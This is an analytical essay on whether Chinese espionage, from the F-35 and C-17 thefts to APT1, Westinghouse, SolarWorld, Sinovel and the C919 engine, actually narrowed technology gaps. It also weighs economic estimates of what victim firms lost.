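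The J-20's timeline suggests that its basic shape did not come from stolen F-35 files. China launched the programme in the late 1990s, the F-35 intrusions began in 2007, and a prototype flew in January 2011. Chengdu, the manufacturer, must have settled the basic shape well before that flight to build and test the parts. The F-35 files could still have helped it with cooling, panel edges or later versions. Earlier espionage is more likely to have influenced the shape. In his 2014 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, James Lewis of CSIS cited parts of an F-117 stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999 and a 2002 hack of an American facility that did stealth research. He thought China would probably have needed years longer to produce a stealth fighter without its espionage.

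Lewis may well be right, but he gave no estimate of when the fighter would otherwise have flown. Forecasts offer one possible baseline. Government Executive's *As China Shows Off J-20 Stealth Fighter, A Bit of Context* (2016) reports that Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, conceded just before the J-20's first public flight that China might be somewhat further ahead than American intelligence had predicted. That same month, Cheung (2011), in *The J-20 Fighter Aircraft and the State of China's Defense Science*, expected the aircraft to need another five to ten years before it was ready for service, and it took between six and seven. The aircraft was early by the first forecast and roughly on time by the second. Beating a forecast could mean that theft helped, or just that American analysts had underestimated Chinese engineers.

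Another company, Shenyang, developed the J-31, which looks much more like the F-35 and first flew about five years after the first F-35 intrusions. The chairman of Shenyang's state-owned parent company boasted that the J-31 would "finish off" the F-35 in the sky, though The Diplomat reported that most aviation experts were sceptical. The two aircraft must differ a great deal internally. The F-35 has a single engine with about 43,000 pounds of thrust. China had no engine close to that powerful in 2012, so Shenyang used two small Russian engines, which required different air ducts, rear fuselage and internal structure. Drawings of an F-35 fuselage would therefore have been useful mostly as a source of ideas.

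The J-35, the carrier version of the J-31, did not fly until 2021, nine years after the J-31. Some of this delay was unrelated to how well China absorbed the stolen technology, because the J-31 began as a company project without a firm order from the Chinese military. But if the stolen design had saved several years of work, the aircraft should have been more attractive to a buyer that wanted a new fighter quickly.

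The stolen files correspond closely to the Y-20 transport, since Su's group took data on the C-17 and China then flew an aircraft of the same general type. The files should also have been easier to use. A transport doesn't have to hide from radar, so its builder can draw on experience with airliners. The Y-20's outline, too, is poor evidence of copying, because large military transports with high wings, four jet engines and a high T-shaped tail date back to the American C-141 of the 1960s. China already flew one, the Russian Il-76, and used its engine in the first Y-20s. Much of the Y-20's design must have existed when Su's conspiracy began, only about four years before the first flight. His files may have helped with testing and fixing faults, but no public evidence ties them to a particular part. The Y-20 has since become established, and a tanker version, the YY-20, now refuels Chinese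 fighters.

### Engines as a test of absorption

Outsiders can follow the engines better than the coatings or the software, because the exhaust nozzle usually reveals the engine type. Engines are also a severe test of whether a country can use foreign technology. The gas in a modern fighter engine is hotter than the melting point of the blades it drives, so each blade needs a special alloy, a nearly flawless casting and tiny internal channels for cooling air. Mauro Gilli said in an interview with Gady that small mistakes, such as impurities in the casting or slight variations in the cooling holes, can wreck an engine.

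China has tried to make fighter engines of this kind since the 1980s, with plenty of foreign help that it obtained legally. It bought Russian Su-27 fighters with their engines and assembled more under licence. When it built its own version, the J-11, the Chinese engines at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the Su-27's, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. The Chinese government then spent about $22 billion on a domestic fighter engine between 2010 and 2015. The WS-15, which Chengdu intended for the J-20, exploded on a test stand in 2015, and three years later a source said that engineers still hadn't found the main cause. Soon after the J-20 appeared, Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College had called engine metallurgy a bottleneck, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Already, but Not Yet*. He also warned that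 the remaining gaps might close quickly, given the quality of China's younger engineers.

He was right that engines were the bottleneck, and partly right about the pace. The J-20 first flew with Russian AL-31 engines. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s on display still had Russian engines, which Gilli and Gilli took as a sign that China didn't trust its own. At the next show, in 2021, the air force flew J-20s with the Chinese WS-10C, which became the standard engine for production aircraft. *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021) still identified the engine as the only area where the J-20 seemed inferior to its American and Russian counterparts, and projected that the WS-15 would enter service around 2025.

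By December 2026 it was unclear whether China had put its WS-15 engine into service on the J-20 fighter. A prototype of an improved version, the J-20A, reportedly flew with two WS-15s in 2023. But Newdick (2026), in *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, observed that the two J-20As at the 2026 Zhuhai show had WS-10-series engines, and that nobody outside China knows how many aircraft have the WS-15. He thinks the WS-15 may still have problems, or the air force may find the latest WS-10 good enough. The latest WS-10s reportedly produce 32,000 to 35,000 pounds of thrust each, while WS-15 prototypes produced at least 36,000 and the engine's designers were aiming for 40,000.

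The extra thrust would let the J-20 supercruise, which means flying faster than sound for long periods without the afterburner, which burns a lot of fuel and makes the aircraft very hot. The F-22 has been able to do this since it entered service in 2005. *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A* (Li, 2026) cites a commentator who says the J-20's Chinese engines already allow sustained supersonic cruising. If that were fully true of the WS-10, China would have less reason to keep working on the WS-15.

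Other Chinese military aircraft have also moved away from Russian engines. The Y-20 switched to the Chinese WS-20. The J-31 prototype flew on Russian RD-93s, and Shenyang reportedly plans to replace the J-35's interim engine with a new Chinese one, the WS-19. China no longer depends on Russia for the J-20's engines, but it took about three decades to reach that point, including a long period when its own engines were unreliable. Stolen files may have helped at some point, but Chinese engineers still had to learn how to make the engines.

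### Has the 2019 verdict held?

Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 inferior to the F-22 in its airframe and electronics as well as its engines. They thought features on its sides and rear would make it easier to detect by radar and by heat. They also criticised its canards, the small wings near the nose, for reflecting radar waves forwards. They had little information about China's radar and data fusion, so they reasoned from reports of trouble with the J-20's flight-control software, which is easier to write than the software for those systems. Such reports can go out of date within a few years, as programmers fix faults.

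They also argued that imitation had saved China little money. They cited estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, and put the saving at 14 to 20 percent, but those estimates give 16 to 30 percent. Neither range is good evidence of how much copying saved, because Chinese wages are lower and the price of an aircraft depends heavily on how many the factory builds.

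The political scientist Robert Farley wrote in The Diplomat that Gilli and Gilli's theory had enormous implications if it was right. But he objected that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everybody else. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat, in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, that stealth had spread remarkably slowly, considering that a Soviet physicist had published the theory behind it in 1962 and that China and Russia had both examined the F-117 wreck. They added that coming second may be worth little, since a good radar can detect a stealth aircraft with a few small defects. They thought the J-20 could not make up for this at close range, because it had weak engines and no cannon.

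Their reply works best for a fight against American F-22s and F-35s, but China also has neighbours, such as India, that have no stealth fighters. Naya Diganta (2026), a Bangladeshi newspaper, reported in July that China had 11 stealth fighters near the Indian border and that India was far from able to match them. CSIS's *Does China's J-20 Rival Other Stealth Fighters?* notes that in 2014 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission rated the J-20 above any fighter that Asia-Pacific countries were then flying. Farley's point has become more important since 2019, mainly because China has built so many J-20s.

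Naya Diganta reports that China had only 50 J-20s in 2019, could build 120 a year by the end of 2025, and had built 300 to 500 in total by the middle of 2026. Balestrieri (2026), in *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters*, uses open sources to estimate that about 500 are in service, compared with the 187 F-22s that the United States built. This comparison slightly overstates China's position, because America and its allies also have more than a thousand F-35s. A large fleet can also have mediocre radars and inexperienced crews, and Balestrieri thinks that Chinese pilots trail American ones. But China could hardly build 120 stealth fighters a year without having solved many of the manufacturing problems that Gilli and Gilli emphasised.

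During sea trials of its newest aircraft carrier, the Fujian, China also launched a J-35 from an electromagnetic catapult, which made China the second country with a stealth fighter that can fly from a carrier. In 2019 the navy's only carrier fighter was the J-15, a copy of an old Russian design so underpowered that it had to take off from a ramp with half its fuel or only four missiles. Some of the improvement since then is due to the catapult, which gives aircraft a push that the ramp could not.

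In December 2024, two large tailless Chinese combat aircraft, which observers call the J-36 and the J-50, were seen flying. The United States had no aircraft of that kind in service for China to copy, and it didn't announce its own next fighter, the F-47, until three months later. Stolen American research could still have influenced the Chinese designs. The aircraft's existence also doesn't show that they work well, and the J-36's unusual third engine may mean that Chengdu couldn't get enough power from two.

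An Asia Times article from June 2025 in the National Security Archive's collection argues that neither China nor Russia has a true stealth aircraft yet, partly because neither has tested its aircraft in combat or against the best foreign radars. The argument about testing is only partly convincing, because China bought Russia's S-400, a leading foreign air-defence system, and can fly its own aircraft against it.

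Gilli and Gilli were right that stolen data did not let China copy an American stealth fighter quickly or cheaply, and nothing since 2019 has overturned that. Their expectation that the technology gap would stay wide now looks much weaker. Within three years of their article, China had replaced the J-20's Russian engines, and it has since turned a small, troubled fleet into the largest force of stealth fighters outside the United States. This progress does not show that hacking was decisive. Whether a J-20A could beat an F-35 depends on coatings, sensors and software that outsiders can't inspect. Newdick reports that the J-20A has improved avionics and possibly a better radar, but that the aircraft at Zhuhai lacked the darker finish observers had associated with new radar-absorbing materials.

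### Defeating the F-35 without copying it

A country can use stolen design data against an aircraft it can't build. The 2009 reports mentioned that the theft might make the F-35 easier to defend against. MITRE treats this risk as separate from copying and calls it exploitation, in which an adversary studies a system's specifications to find its weak points. Chinese engineers would need to know how the finished engine behaves, but not how to cast its turbine blades.

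Several items in the Snowden documents seem at least as useful for fighting the F-35 as for building one. A map of the hot areas on the rear of the aircraft could help someone design an infrared sensor or a heat-seeking missile. An engineer can use the number and types of modules in the aircraft's radar to estimate the radar's range and the power needed to jam it. Lewis made a similar point about the other systems that the Defense Science Board listed as compromised. They included the Patriot and THAAD missile defences and the Aegis system on American warships, all of which China might have to get past in a war over Taiwan.

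Whether the theft helped China counter the F-35 is even harder to verify than whether it helped China copy the aircraft, because a successful countermeasure would be secret until a war. China has worked on detecting stealth aircraft. It displayed what it described as a counter-stealth quantum radar at Zhuhai in 2018, and Chinese state media say that the J-20A's new optical sensors, with eight lenses under the nose instead of six, may help it find stealth aircraft. But it is widely known among engineers that stealth shaping works less well against long-wavelength radars, and Chinese companies would have built such radars without stealing anything. They might learn from the files where to look and how sensitive their equipment has to be, which could save them years of guessing or almost no time, depending on how much of the classified data was missing from the files.

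Stolen specifications also go out of date. The F-35 entered American service in 2015, seven or eight years after the intrusions, and Lockheed has rewritten much of its software since. Once the Pentagon knows that an enemy has seen its software and jamming techniques, it can change them fairly cheaply, but changing the shape of the airframe or moving the hot spots would be expensive. Because the thieves encrypted what they copied, the aircraft's designers could not be sure which of its weaknesses China had learned about.

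## Did APT1 and other company hacks make Chinese firms competitive?

Investigators of the best-known hacks of American firms learned a great deal about the thieves but very little about who used the stolen files. This is so even though a company's gains from theft should be easier to see than an air force's, since companies sell their products openly and many publish accounts. The clearest case of a Chinese company exploiting stolen technology began with a disloyal employee of the victim and involved no hacking.

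### APT1 and the limits of forensic evidence

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) is one of the most detailed public accounts of a Chinese hacking unit. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for skilled intruders who keep coming back to the same networks. Mandiant found that the group had broken into at least 141 organisations, 115 of them in the United States, across 20 industries since 2006. Among the 91 victims for which Mandiant could determine how long the access lasted, the average was 356 days and the longest was almost five years. The group usually got in by sending an email with a malicious attachment or link. When one recipient replied that the message might not be genuine, someone in the group answered "It's legit" within 20 minutes.

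APT1 took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from a single victim in ten months. Mandiant extrapolated its total of hundreds of terabytes, because the group deleted its archives after copying them and few victims had kept records of what left their networks. Even a total of 200 terabytes would require an average loss of about 1.4 terabytes per victim, which is plausible, since it is roughly a fifth of the largest theft Mandiant saw. Prosecutors later accused the same hackers of taking at least 1.4 gigabytes, about a thousandth of that average, from the reactor maker Westinghouse, including emails belonging to its chief executive.

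Mandiant's case that APT1 was the Chinese army's Unit 61398 was circumstantial but strong. Over two years, it recorded 1,905 logins by the intruders to computers they used for attacks. More than 97 percent came from Shanghai internet addresses and machines set to simplified Chinese. Two of the four networks behind the activity served the district where Unit 61398 has a twelve-storey building. The unit recruited English speakers trained in network security, and the state-owned China Telecom had given it special fibre-optic lines, citing national defence. Mandiant acknowledged one unlikely alternative, that a second secret organisation with the same skills was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

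The American charges of May 2014 made that alternative still less likely. One of the five officers charged, Wang Dong, used the nickname UglyGorilla, which Mandiant had already published. According to the indictment (copy in the National Security Archive), the hackers typically switched web addresses on at the start of the Shanghai working day and off for lunch. China called the charges "made up", according to DW's *US alleges China cyber spying*.

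Evidence of this kind can show that somebody entered a network, whose accounts they opened and sometimes which files they packaged and sent out. Outside investigators lose track of the files once they reach a server the hackers control. Mandiant admitted that it had no direct evidence of who received the stolen data or how anybody processed so much of it. It inferred from the scale of the operation that the hackers must have had linguists and industry experts to take requests and deliver results. It also thought that so large an effort would be surprising if nobody was profiting from it. This last argument is rather weak, because a military unit can defend its budget for years by reporting how much it has collected.

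Mandiant also noted that APT1's victims included companies in at least four of the seven industries that China's five-year plan had marked for growth. But APT1 stole from companies in 20 industries, so it would have hit most of the government's priorities by chance, and Mandiant thought that the group didn't target industries systematically.

Mandiant offered one possible example of a commercial benefit from hacking. In 2008 APT1 broke into a company in a wholesale industry, and over the next two and a half years it repeatedly got into the email of several executives. During that period, news organisations reported that China had negotiated a double-digit cut in the price of one of the company's main commodities. Mandiant accepted that this might be a coincidence. Commodity prices swung sharply in those years because of the financial crisis, so a large buyer could have won a big reduction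 without stolen information. Mandiant did not compare the Chinese price with what other large customers paid in the same months, which would have been a fair test.

### Westinghouse: a customer that was already buying the design

The 2014 indictment comes closer to identifying possible beneficiaries, because prosecutors described each theft alongside the victim's dealings with Chinese companies. The U.S. Department of Justice (2014) included the usual reminder that an indictment is only an accusation, and the case has not gone to trial.

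In July 2007 Westinghouse agreed to build four of its AP1000 nuclear power plants for a Chinese state-owned company, which Asia Times identifies as SNPTC, the State Nuclear Power Technology Corporation. The contracts gave SNPTC some of the technology, with restrictions. For instance, SNPTC could not export components for reactors that competed with Westinghouse's, and it needed approval to share the technology with companies outside an agreed list. Westinghouse had staff working on the transfer, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2016).

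In May 2010, one of the officers allegedly copied the specifications for the AP1000's pipes, their supports and their routes through the buildings. Laying out a nuclear plant's pipes takes a lot of engineering time, since each one must withstand heat, pressure and earthquakes and leave room for the others. Prosecutors argued that a competitor with these files could build a similar plant without paying for that part of the research.

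The theft could have saved SNPTC only the cost of obtaining whatever Westinghouse was withholding, or let it see some details sooner. It might also have given the company a copy free of the contract's restrictions, though using that copy openly would have risked a dispute. SNPTC later developed a larger reactor, the CAP1400, from the AP1000. The licensed transfer is enough to explain the similarities between the two designs, and no public evidence links the stolen pipe drawings to the CAP1400.

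Emails stolen a few months later could have been useful immediately. In late 2010 the two companies were negotiating over more plants, and Westinghouse wanted an agreement ready to sign during a Chinese state visit to Washington in January 2011. According to prosecutors, on three days between 30 December and 5 January the same officer stole senior managers' emails about Westinghouse's strategy for reaching a deal and its thoughts about competing with its own customer one day. Westinghouse announced two agreements with SNPTC that January. An SNPTC negotiator who had read the emails would have known how much the deadline mattered to Westinghouse, but nobody outside the two companies knows whether SNPTC saw them or got better terms.

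### SolarWorld: cost figures, legal files and a new kind of cell

Hackers broke into the American subsidiaries of SolarWorld, a German solar manufacturer, at least 13 times between May and September 2012. They took thousands of emails and files from at least seven employees. Prosecutors said these included cash-flow spreadsheets, which a rival could use to estimate how long SolarWorld would survive a price war, and the exact cost of everything that went into its panels. SolarWorld later estimated that the attacks cost it more than $120 million in sales and revenue, according to E&E News' *Energy weighs on Trump's $60B China action*.

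The stolen cost figures cannot have started the price war, because SolarWorld was already leading a trade case against cheap Chinese panels in October 2011, seven months before the first of these intrusions. The figures might later have helped a Chinese company decide how far to cut prices.

The theft of SolarWorld's confidential exchanges with its lawyers didn't win the trade case for the Chinese side. The US government still imposed heavy duties on Chinese panels, and several Chinese manufacturers then reported lower sales for 2012. SolarWorld suspected that the theft had distorted the outcome, for example by making the duties too low. It asked the Commerce Department to investigate the Chinese government's "potential provision" of the data to Chinese solar firms, according to PV Tech's *Commerce takes more time to consider cyberhacking impact on solar case*. The word "potential" suggests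 that SolarWorld couldn't prove who had received its files.

SolarWorld's most serious claim was that the stolen data had helped Chinese companies, including JA Solar, adopt PERC cells much faster. Jürgen Stein, the chief executive of its American business, made the claim in testimony in 2017. A PERC cell has an extra layer on its back that reflects unused light into the silicon and reduces electrical losses, so a panel of the same size produces more power. JA Solar called the claim baseless and said it had been working on PERC since 2009, according to pv magazine's *JA Solar issues strong response to IP theft allegations* (2018).

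Neither company is a neutral source. Researchers at the University of New South Wales had published the basic PERC cell in 1989, so the idea was never SolarWorld's secret, but methods for producing it cheaply in a factory could well have been. JA Solar could have used such methods, because it already ran modern production lines and would have needed only settings and measurements. In their account of the SolarWorld hack, prosecutors described what a Chinese competitor could have done with the data but identified no company that received it, although pv magazine reported that the indictment described the hackers' information as going to Chinese state-owned companies.

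### Steel, aluminium and the missing customer

The hackers took correspondence and information for regaining network access from the metals companies, but prosecutors did not describe any theft of metallurgical technology. In February 2010, about two weeks before a preliminary American ruling on Chinese steel pipe, they sent about 20 U.S. Steel employees emails that appeared to come from the chief executive. They later copied the names and descriptions of more than 1,700 of the company's computers. They stole the passwords of at least 7,000 employees at Allegheny Technologies, a specialty metals firm, the day after the board of its joint venture with a Chinese state company met in Shanghai. They also took a week of emails from the United Steelworkers union about its campaign against Chinese trade practices. Unidentified hackers copied 2,907 emails from the aluminium maker Alcoa a few months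 after it announced a joint investment with another Chinese state company.

Anyone who read these emails would have known what the Americans planned to argue, but the Chinese side still lost the main disputes. The United States imposed duties on the steel pipe, and imports from China fell sharply. The World Trade Organization decided Allegheny's dispute in the company's favour. The stolen material may have softened a few of these defeats, but it did not prevent them.

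The steel case comes closest to identifying a customer. According to the indictment, from about 2006 until at least 2009, Unit 61398 assigned one of the five officers to do programming work for a large Chinese state-owned steel company. The work included a "secret" database to hold intelligence on the iron and steel industries, including American firms. So the unit had at least one paying client in an industry it was hacking. Prosecutors did not describe what the database contained or any decision the company made using it.

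In 2018 the US Trade Representative claimed, in a report quoted by Asia Times, that the US government had evidence of "a formal request and feedback loop" between Chinese hackers and state-owned companies, with a classified system for exchanging the information. If that is right, stolen files reached Chinese companies more reliably than the sceptics of 2014 and 2015 thought. But the Trade Representative was making the case for tariffs at the time, and the evidence is secret.

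### Sinovel: stolen code at work in turbines

American prosecutors traced stolen technology into a product in the case of Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines. AMSC, formerly American Superconductor, supplied Sinovel with software that regulates the flow of electricity from a turbine to the grid. In March 2011 Sinovel had contracts with AMSC worth more than $800 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*, Sinovel decided to take the software and stop paying.

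The code came from an insider, Dejan Karabasevic, who ran the automation engineering department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. Two Sinovel managers recruited him, and on 7 March 2011 he downloaded the source code from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt. Sinovel then installed software built from it in several Massachusetts turbines, whose American builders helped investigators prove the theft. A jury convicted Sinovel in 2018 after an 11-day trial, so this evidence, unlike the allegations in the 2014 indictment, has been tested in court.

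Sinovel needed very little preparation to use AMSC's code. It already made turbines designed to run the software, so it did not have to build a factory or find a new supplier. It had also recruited a man who understood the code and could presumably fix it when something went wrong. A hacker who copied the same files for a company with different turbines would have helped it much less. The case is therefore good evidence that stolen software can benefit a company quickly, but it tells us little about the effects of hacking.

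AMSC lost more than $1 billion in stock market value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. The court put AMSC's losses from the theft above $550 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*. Sinovel paid a fine of $1.5 million, the legal maximum, and agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of those losses. Sinovel's gain is harder to calculate, because it avoided much of an $800 million bill but also gave up the equipment and services that money would have bought.

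The stolen software did not make Sinovel competitive for long. Sinovel was already China's largest turbine maker in 2010, before the theft. It had heavy losses from 2012, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange delisted it in 2020. A slump in the Chinese wind market and Sinovel's accounting scandal contributed heavily to this decline. Control software is only one part of a turbine business, and getting it for free could not make up for problems elsewhere.

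### The C919 and its foreign engines

The C919 is a single-aisle airliner that the state-owned manufacturer COMAC built to compete with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. Chinese intelligence targeted its suppliers for years. ITIF identifies the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, based in Nanjing, as the part of the ministry involved in targeting American aerospace technology. In October 2018, American prosecutors charged ten people, including two of the branch's officers, over a campaign that ran from 2010 to 2015. They accused the group of hacking a French aerospace manufacturer and several companies that made parts for an airliner engine the French firm was developing with an American partner. A Chinese state-owned company was working on a comparable engine at the time. The prosecutors' description of the French-American engine fits the LEAP, made by a joint venture of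 GE Aerospace and France's Safran. One version, the LEAP-1C, powers the C919.

The branch also courted engineers. Xu Yanjun was a deputy division director there, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018). Prosecutors accused him of conspiring from 2013 to April 2018 to steal aviation trade secrets for the ministry and for an aeronautical university in Nanjing, and a jury convicted him in 2021. The branch was still courting engineers three years after the hacking campaign ended, which suggests that the stolen files had left gaps, though a well-funded agency might have used both methods anyway.

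COMAC has produced a working airliner, the C919. It first flew in May 2017, received Chinese certification in September 2022 and made its first commercial flight in May 2023, according to *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026) on the Chinese news site Guancha. By October 2026, it had carried more than 8.4 million passengers, according to *China's homegrown C919 jet carries over 8.4M passengers* (闫, 2026). *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) reported that in July European test pilots had almost finished flying the aircraft and had found no major hardware risks, but that nobody could say when Europe would certify it.

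Every C919 in airline service still flies on LEAP-1C engines. In 2025 the Trump administration suspended exports of the engines during a trade dispute, then allowed them again. CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* reports that COMAC's deliveries fell 35 percent in 2026 and attributes the drop to trade tensions that restricted its access to Western engines and avionics. Chinese airlines could still keep the production line busy. But CAPA distinguishes a large home market from international competitiveness, which also depends on reliability, maintenance and a steady supply of parts abroad.

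China's replacement engine, the CJ-1000A, had completed most of its certification tests by late November 2026. 于, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese regulators may approve it in 2027 or 2028. Flight tests on the C919 would come after that, and the regulator would have to recheck the aircraft's structural loads, wing aerodynamics and flight controls with the new engine attached. The developers aim for the CJ-1000 series to burn 7 percent less fuel than the LEAP-1C, but airlines will learn the true figure only by flying the engine on ordinary routes.

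If approval comes on that schedule, China will have its own engine for the C919 some 17 or 18 years after the first intrusions. Stolen data may still have shortened the work, but certification limits how much time it could save. An engine has to keep running after it swallows birds, water and ice, and the regulator requires proof from tests of that particular engine. Chinese engineers could learn about a likely failure from a stolen LEAP test report, but they would still have to run their own tests. Commercial standards are also harsher than military ones in some ways. China's air force could tolerate early fighter engines that needed constant overhauls, but an airline loses money whenever an aircraft is grounded.

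### Which stolen items paid quickly

How soon a stolen file can pay depends mostly on what else the recipient needs in order to use it.

| Stolen item | What the recipient also needs | How soon it could pay | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMSC's control software | Turbines that can run it, someone who knows the code | Months | Turbines in Massachusetts ran it |
| Westinghouse's negotiating emails | A translator and a deal in progress | Days | None |
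| SolarWorld's production costs | Factories that can already sell for less | Weeks | None, and the price war came first |
| SolarWorld's production data | Similar production lines | Months to a few years | Disputed |
| AP1000 pipe specifications | The rest of the reactor design | Years | None |
| Airliner engine data | Alloys, precise casting, test rigs, certification | Many years | No approved engine by December 2026 |

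The times in the table are rough judgments. The stolen items that could help a company soonest also left the least evidence. A stolen program can be recognised by comparing it with the original, but a buyer who has read the seller's emails looks like any other good negotiator. The lack of proof in the Westinghouse case is therefore weaker evidence against a gain than it would be in a case involving an engine.

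However, the gain from bargaining is limited. Suppose a supplier would accept $900 million for equipment that would normally sell for $1 billion. A buyer that learns this minimum from a stolen email can save up to $100 million without any engineering work. It can't save more than that because the supplier would reject a lower offer, and the email loses most of its value once both sides have signed.

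Money saved in this way narrows a technology gap only if the buyer spends it on improving its technology, for example through research. For a small private company, $100 million might pay for a laboratory it could not otherwise afford. The suspected beneficiaries of the Westinghouse, steel and aluminium thefts were state-owned companies, which could already get research money and cheap loans from the Chinese government. A better price on four reactors was therefore unlikely to determine whether China learned to design its own.

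## What do the economic data say about losses and gains?

Individual cases seldom show who used the stolen files, but an effect might appear across many thefts. Economists can check whether victim firms did worse than similar firms, or whether industries that received a lot of stolen information became more productive. Until recently hardly anyone had done either, and people arguing about Chinese espionage relied on estimates of national damage that are based on very little measurement.

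### The headline damage estimates

The most quoted figure comes from the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, or IP Commission, a private group led by a former US director of national intelligence and a former ambassador to China. In 2017 it estimated that intellectual property theft cost the American economy between $225 billion and $600 billion a year. The range is the sum of its estimates for counterfeit goods ($29 billion to $41 billion), pirated software (about $18 billion) and stolen trade secrets ($180 billion to $540 billion).

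Trade secrets therefore make up 80 to 90 percent of the total. The Commission estimated that part from the size of the economy rather than by counting thefts. It took a range of 1 to 3 percent of gross domestic product from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PwC and the Center for Responsible Enterprise and Trade, and applied it to an economy of $18 trillion. The 2014 study based its percentages largely on analogies with other illicit activities, such as corruption, whose size is also mostly guessed.

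Other estimates are far smaller. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) cites an FBI figure of about $19 billion a year for the United States and a consultancy's figure of €11.8 billion for Germany, both from the lower end of a wide range. The top of the IP Commission's range for trade secrets is 28 times the FBI's figure. Because they differ so much, neither number is much use for judging whether the problem is growing or shrinking.

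Even an accurate total would not measure China's gain. It would include thefts by people of every nationality, and Kao and Tadepalli point out that most corporate espionage cases involve a domestic competitor and no foreign country. It would also measure what the victims lost rather than what the thieves gained, and even the losses are hard to estimate. In the Coca-Cola case, for example, the owners of the coatings would have lost the full $120 million development cost only if copying had made the coatings commercially worthless.

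### The firms that spies robbed

Kao and Tadepalli searched court filings, Justice Department announcements, think-tank lists and news reports from 1995 to 2024, and found 164 attempts to steal proprietary information from firms, mostly American ones. They attributed 129 of these to China. In 126 of the 164 attempts, the thief delivered the information to a beneficiary; the other 38 failed. The list leaves out forced technology transfer and thefts of customer data alone, but includes some non-technical secrets. For example, a manager at the sprinkler maker Orbit Irrigation told a Chinese competitor about Orbit's pricing strategy, and the competitor used it to undercut Orbit.

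More than half of the companies spied on were among the three largest listed firms in their narrowly defined industry. Chipmakers suffered the most incidents, with ten, followed by makers of plastics and paints. Of the industries that spies targeted, 88 percent make goods with both civilian and military uses, compared with 47 percent of all industries.

To measure the damage, the two economists used an event study, which lines up all the victims by the year in which the theft began and follows them before and after it. In simplified form, the model is:

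log revenue = effect of years since the theft + firm effect + industry-and-year effect + error

The firm effect accounts for some companies always being bigger than others. The industry-and-year effect removes booms and slumps that hit a whole industry, so the model compares a paint company whose secrets were stolen with other paint companies in the same year. The difference that remains after the theft is the estimated damage.

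Within five years of the theft, the victims' revenue was about 40 percent lower than this comparison predicted, and it stayed low for the rest of the eight years plotted. Because the 40 percent is measured against predicted revenue, a victim's own sales may have fallen by less. Suppose two firms each sell $1 billion a year, and one is robbed. If five years later the robbed firm sells $900 million and the other sells $1.5 billion, the robbed firm is 40 percent behind, though its own sales have fallen by only 10 percent. Averaged over all the years after the theft, the estimated shortfall is about 24 percent.

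The economists ran the same comparison for firms that spies had tried and failed to steal from. Their average revenue was only about 5 percent lower, statistically indistinguishable from no change. A difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

The result for research spending is weaker than the headline figure of 40 percent suggests. Research spending fell by about 16 percent on average over the years after a theft, and the data don't rule out an equal drop at firms where the theft failed. The drop became large only after many years, so the effect may be real but slow to appear.

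The comparison with failed thefts is also imperfect. Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge that firms with poor security may be badly run in other ways, which would make them both easier to rob and more likely to decline. They found no statistically significant differences between the two groups before the thefts, but this is only mildly reassuring because there were so few firms. The robbed firms had about 80 percent more revenue on average, and even that difference was not statistically significant.

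A 40 percent loss from one stolen secret is still hard to believe, since many victims are large firms with many products. The estimate may be so high partly because it covers more than one theft. Kao and Tadepalli measure each victim's decline from the first known incident, so their estimate includes the damage from later thefts at the same firm and from any undetected ones.

Victims' share prices also fell, typically before the theft became public. Within two years of the start of a theft, their shares had lost 20 to 30 percent relative to what the wider market's movements would predict, while the public typically learned of the theft after 2.2 years. Investors were presumably reacting to worsening business. Shares fell only about 4 percent in the week after the news came out, and that estimate is imprecise. A study of the announcement alone would miss most of the loss, which may help explain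 why Searle and Vivian found such small effects.

Losses varied greatly by industry and kind of secret. The fall in revenue occurred entirely in cases where the victim had claimed above-average damages in court, so these claims are somewhat informative even if the dollar amounts are inflated. Revenue also fell most in industries that spend relatively little on research. The economists favor the explanation that a firm in a slow-moving industry may depend on a few key technologies for decades, while a firm in a fast-moving one would soon have replaced the stolen technology anyway. They also accept that firms in low-research industries may be less able to invent their way around a copy, or may have profit margins too thin to survive a new competitor.

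If the preferred explanation is right, it matters for technology gaps as well as losses. A stolen process for making paint might be useful to a thief for twenty years, whereas a stolen chip design may be out of date before the thief's factory is ready. Governments tend to worry most about technology gaps in fast-moving industries.

The victims did not visibly become more secretive. If anything, they filed more patents per dollar of research, and they did not leave the Chinese market or hire fewer Chinese science graduates. The number of Asian scientists at these firms fell by 50 percent, compared with 30 percent for other scientists, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Kao and Tadepalli think Asian scientists probably had better job offers elsewhere. So there is little sign that firms cut research because they doubted they could keep secrets, and lost sales are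 the more likely reason.

### Trade figures and the missing Chinese gain

The thieves' gains are much harder to determine. Only 27 of the cases involved a suspected beneficiary listed on a stock exchange. In the others, the secrets went to start-ups, small private firms, universities or government agencies, or their destination is unknown. Kao and Tadepalli therefore turned to exports, since a country usually exports more of a product as it gets better at making it.

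This part of the study uses only the cases attributed to China and compares exports of the targeted products with exports of closely related products that spies had not targeted. Ten years after the first theft, American exports of the targeted products were about 40 percent lower than expected from this comparison. Chinese exports fell at first and later recovered, so they did not make up for the American loss. World exports of these products were about 10 percent lower, which suggests that producers in other countries didn't replace the Americans either.

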